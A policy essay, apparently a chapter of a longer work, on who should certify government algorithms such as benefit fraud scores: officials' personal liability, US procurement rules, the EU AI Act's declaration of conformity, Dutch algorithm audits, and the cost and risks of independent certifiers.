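The argument for copying them is strongest where an official knows of a specific problem and has the power to address it. Suppose the reviewer writes that nobody tested the fraud score on seasonal workers, and the fraud manager signs the same afternoon without asking for a test. A prosecutor using a rule like section 906 would probably fail, because the manager made no false statement. Ordering the test was an obvious step and the reviewer's comment would be in the file, so a "reasonable steps" case could succeed, and the manager would know that before signing.

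This standard could also protect careful officials. A manager who had the system tested, limited the use of the score and acted on early complaints would have a good defence even if a fault nobody could have foreseen harmed people. Without it, how managers are treated depends on how angry the public and their superiors are.

The banks' approach is harder to copy in government. A bank's chief executive is paid very well to accept legal risk and can usually stop a project, while a government fraud manager earns a civil servant's salary and may have inherited a system that a minister announced in public. Threatening the manager with a large fine could turn the certificate into a "moral crumple zone", a way of blaming someone who had little control over the system. Robodebt also shows that the most damaging act may be someone else's removal of a warning from the papers before they reach the signatory.

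Fear of blame also produces paperwork. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many executives began asking subordinates to sign certificates before signing for the company themselves. Done well, this makes each specialist answer for their own work, but it can also leave the fraud manager with fifteen signatures that nobody has thought about and a file that is harder to read. A government could limit the paperwork by judging signatories on whether they took a few specific steps, such as obtaining test results for each group and answering the reviewer's comments in writing, rather than on the length of the file.

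Refusal to sign is a more complicated risk, because sometimes the public needs an official to refuse. If nobody at the Post Office had been willing to vouch for Horizon in court after 2013, that would have been valuable information. But officials face penalties for approving a bad system and hardly ever for blocking a good one. Suppose a new score would spare 1,960 honest claimants an investigation each year, as in the earlier comparison of two models. An official who refused to approve it out of caution would face no penalty, but those claimants would still be investigated. An agency should therefore require written reasons for a refusal as well as for an approval, and let a more senior official overrule a refusal only by signing in their own name.

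The evidence does not justify copying the prison terms, except for officials who knowingly certify something false. Moderate penalties that officials cannot escape by changing jobs, such as a public finding or a ban of some years on approving systems, seem more promising. They would be fair only if the agency gave the signatory the authority to refuse, enough time to read the file and access to the test results.

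## Could someone other than the agency certify the system?

Officials who certify their own agency's system work for the organisation that wants to use it. An outside certifier has less reason to approve a bad system, but also needs access to the system, enough knowledge to judge it and the power to stop it. The internal reviewers in US agencies and Canada's peer reviewers lack that power. None of the alternatives is strong in all four of independence, access, knowledge and power.

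| Certifier | Independence | Access | Competence | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Very little, since it profits from the sale | Full access to the model, little to the agency's procedures | Knows the model best | Can refuse to sell |
| EU notified body | Separate from the vendor, which normally chooses and pays it | Documents and test data, and the model as a last resort | Must employ specialists | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
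| Public auditor | High | Good access to government records, less to the vendor's | Strong on management and IT controls | None |
| Independent certifying agency | High, unless industry or ministers gain influence over it | Depends on the law that creates it | Must recruit scarce experts | Can refuse a certificate |
| Public review | High, but the agency writes the evidence | Only what the agency publishes | Varies | The agency must wait for approval |

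### What US vendors must disclose

A US agency can at least make the vendor supply evidence. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies have put out to tender or renewed since about October 2025. If a system is likely to be high-impact, the agency should require enough information from the vendor to complete the impact assessment.

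The contract must describe how the vendor tests the system, and the vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation. The agency may let the vendor do this testing, but should then get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat, if feasible. The contract must not prevent the agency from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally. The fraud manager can therefore see them before signing, but the vendor may still be able to keep them from claimants.

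M-25-22 is weaker on what happens after launch. It encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version and return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking vendors for advance notice of new AI features.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole US government, added firmer terms for large language models in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time.

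A vendor that promises only reasonable efforts has not necessarily broken its contract if its model invents a date while summarising a claimant's file. An agency that wants a warranty should write a measurable one, such as a maximum share of summaries with a wrong date in a test on the agency's own files.

The vendor must also report within seven days any change that makes the model materially more biased, less truthful or less well safeguarded. This helps with silent updates, but an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year could process about 1,900 before the notice arrived.

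*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product. The clause would cover the tool that summarises claimants' files, but not a conventional fraud score. It overrides conflicting terms of service and requires the vendor to report a material violation within 72 hours. The vendor must also document its checks on subcontractors and collect their attestations, so its assurance may depend on statements by companies the agency has never dealt with.

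Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other technology companies criticised parts of the earlier drafts, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the requirement that vendors follow "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The final clause drops most of the language about these principles, but vendors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". According to *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology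 called the clause a significant improvement, although an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

McSherry's objection matters for certification because a certifier can't test a model against a standard that no one can define. Trade secrets may be another obstacle, since the June draft exempted them from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency that needs a vendor's test methods should check that its contract has no such exemption.

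### Thirteen federal purchases

Good contract terms help only if agencies use them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by GSA. It draws on 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, all of which predate M-25-22. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the findings illustrate problems but do not show how common those problems are.

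The Defense Department first funded Maven, which finds potential targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the system quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. That contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.

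Veterans Affairs officials buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. An agency buying a fraud score is in a very similar position. Officials who cannot tell which vendor is best will also find it hard to judge whether the vendor's test was good.

Agencies also failed to record what they learned. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA went on using the vendor for another 12 months. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect such lessons systematically. GAO recommended that they do so, and all four agreed.

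Some practices worked better. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones, and GSA was testing language models repeatedly to see whether new versions justified their higher prices. But an outside certifier would face the same difficulty that officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology described to GAO: AI services vary so much that well-defined, universal tests for them do not exist yet.

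### The EU declaration of conformity

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before anyone can sell or use it. The provider is usually the vendor, but an agency is also a provider if it builds a system for its own use or puts its own name on one it bought.

For most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those that help decide who gets benefits, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. If the fraud score were sold in Europe, no outsider would have to examine it.

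The main exception is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A provider may check its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the official EU technical standards or specifications. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, a notified body must do the assessment. Notified bodies are outside organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have approved for this work. When the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the usual assessment for that product.

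A notified body examines the provider's quality system and documentation. It can ask for more tests, run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and obtain the trained model if nothing else is enough. Its certificate for a listed system lasts up to four years. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment.

Whether or not a notified body was involved, Article 47 requires the provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The declaration includes the name and function of the person who signed it, but the provider takes sole responsibility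 for it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher of the two limits applies.

Evidence can contradict such a declaration, whereas it can hardly contradict an American official's acceptance of risk. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure. The vendor could sign the declaration for a fraud score whose flags are wrong three times out of four, provided it disclosed the accuracy and could defend it as good enough for choosing which claims to investigate. The vendor also cannot vouch for what it does not know about, such as the old rule in the payment system that suspends a claim after 14 days.

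The EU planned to apply these duties to listed systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Until those dates, a European agency that wants a declaration has to ask for one in the contract.

A notified body's approval does not guarantee that anyone has examined the product closely. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone after a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that, under the rules then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make surprise inspections, but had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since made surprise inspections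 of medical device makers compulsory. A vendor could similarly deceive a notified body that reads its test report without running the model.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

Public auditors don't have a product to sell or a client to please. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is unusual in applying one set of requirements to very different systems at nine organisations. The auditors had to write the requirements themselves, in consultation with government bodies, because the government had none.

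The auditors had introduced their framework a year earlier in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The auditors tried it on three algorithms, were able to analyse all of them, and concluded that an algorithm does not have to be a black box.

For its 2022 audit, the Court of Audit chose nine algorithms that were in use, affected citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex algorithms from different policy areas. According to its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), three met all the basic requirements: an automated check of whether people are medically fit to drive, a program that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one that checks benefit payments.

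The six failures varied in seriousness. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The other three failures came from weak IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

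The auditors chose algorithms for their risk, so we can't infer that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Most of the reported failures concerned how organisations managed an algorithm rather than how often it was wrong. Still, an agency could have found these problems before launch if someone had asked for a list of users or a bias test.

The audit also showed the limits of a body that can only recommend. The minister for digital affairs acted immediately, but the Court of Audit called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It could not order either to stop using an algorithm. It also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

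A second audit, in October 2024, was broader but less detailed. The Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experimental. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the public register of algorithms listed only 5% of the 433 systems and that organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024) instead reports that this was true of almost half of the 120 systems in regular use. By either account, dozens of systems were running without a proper assessment more than two years after the first audit.

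### A national body for police technology

In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee proposed a national body to set scientific standards for police technology and certify new tools against them. At the time, each of the 43 local police forces in England and Wales could buy its own technology and judge whether it worked. The new body would be independent of government and have its own budget. Forces would still choose their own tools, but could use only certified ones.

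The government refused that summer. It argued that the police already faced a comprehensive set of checks, and that certification could create false confidence in a product.

The first reason is unconvincing. In the Bridges case, the existing checks did expose South Wales Police's failure to look into bias, but only after years of use and a lawsuit by one citizen. The second reason is better because a force can misuse an accurate tool. Face-recognition software that works well in a trial may do much worse with a poor watchlist or in bad light. But the force needs evidence about the software in any case, so this is a reason to state on the certificate which uses it covers. The government's position had shifted somewhat by December 2025, when it began consulting on a new legal framework for police facial recognition, with a body to oversee it.

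### Letting the public decide

Green's "institutional oversight" would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to publish a written justification of the algorithm and get the public's approval before using it. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if a human checked every output. It would also have to show that the human check works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

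For the fraud score, the agency would have to publish something like the results of the test with dummy claims, including how many wrong flags the caseworkers cleared, rather than just state that a caseworker reviews every flag. If it had never run such a test, it could not use the score. Under M-25-21, by contrast, a signatory who knows that this evidence is missing can accept the risk and go ahead.

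The main weakness is that the agency writes the justification. Citizens and councillors can spot a missing test, but they can rarely tell whether a test was fair. They also cannot see anything the vendor insists on keeping secret.

An independent agency could certify the system. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, a 2021 article by Bunnell, proposes that US states and cities set up Algorithmic Transparency Commissions with the power to make rules, decide disputes and enforce their decisions. As an example of what can go wrong without such scrutiny, the article cites Colorado, where more than 900 mistakes in the state's benefits system led to hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about medical, food and welfare benefits. Bunnell wants the commissions to make algorithms more transparent while protecting companies' proprietary information. They could do this by examining a vendor's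 code in confidence and publishing their conclusions.

Enforcement powers matter because bodies without them have struggled. In 2017 New York City passed the first US law requiring a review of a government's automated decision systems. The city set up a task force that could only make recommendations, and some of its members complained publicly that officials would not give them information about the systems. Bunnell concludes that such transparency and oversight measures have largely failed to change how governments use algorithms.

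### Delay, cost, capture and scarce experts

Outside approval takes time, and delay can harm people. If a six-month review holds up a model that would spare 1,960 honest claimants an investigation each year, about 980 people are investigated needlessly in the meantime. But if a review of the original fraud score finds the problem with seasonal workers, and the vendor reduces the share of honest seasonal workers flagged from 15% to 5%, the change spares 980 people an investigation every year. Whether reviews do more good than harm therefore depends on how often they find something serious, which nobody has measured for government algorithms.

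Public approval can be particularly slow. San Diego passed a law in 2022 that required the city council to approve surveillance technology, including equipment the city already owned. The city soon had to extend the deadline for existing equipment, and it narrowed the law in 2024. A government that adopts Green's proposal should probably start with new systems that can cut off someone's income or send police to their door.

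The cost of outside certification is a smaller obstacle than it seems. US agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. If each use took one specialist six weeks to examine, and each specialist worked 44 weeks a year, examining them all in a year would take about 61 people. At an assumed $250,000 per person, including overheads, that would cost roughly $15 million, not counting repeat tests of new versions. By comparison, the Australian government agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation for Robodebt alone.

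Finding 61 such people would be much harder. All five agencies that GAO interviewed about buying AI had limited access to technical experts, and a new body would compete with them for the same staff. But this scarcity is also a reason for agencies to share experts. If 20 agencies buy the same model, one team can examine its code and training data for all of them. Each agency would then need to test only how the model performs on its own claimants.

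A body that is short of experts is also easier for industry to capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A certifier needs independence from ministers as well as vendors, because it may hesitate to reject the favourite project of a minister who controls its budget. The Lords committee's idea of a separate budget would help. So would assigning examiners to systems at random, so that vendors cannot choose a lenient one, and having public auditors repeat a sample of the examinations.

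Outside certification also gives the agency someone else to blame. If the score wrongly flags hundreds of people, the fraud manager can point to the certificate, and the certifier can reply that it never examined the way the agency used the score. The Court of Appeal did not let South Wales Police delegate its equality duty to a vendor, and a benefits agency should not be allowed to delegate its responsibility to a certifier. The outside certificate should cover the model, but the fraud manager should still vouch for how it performs on the agency's own claimants, how much time caseworkers have, and what the payment system does on day 14.
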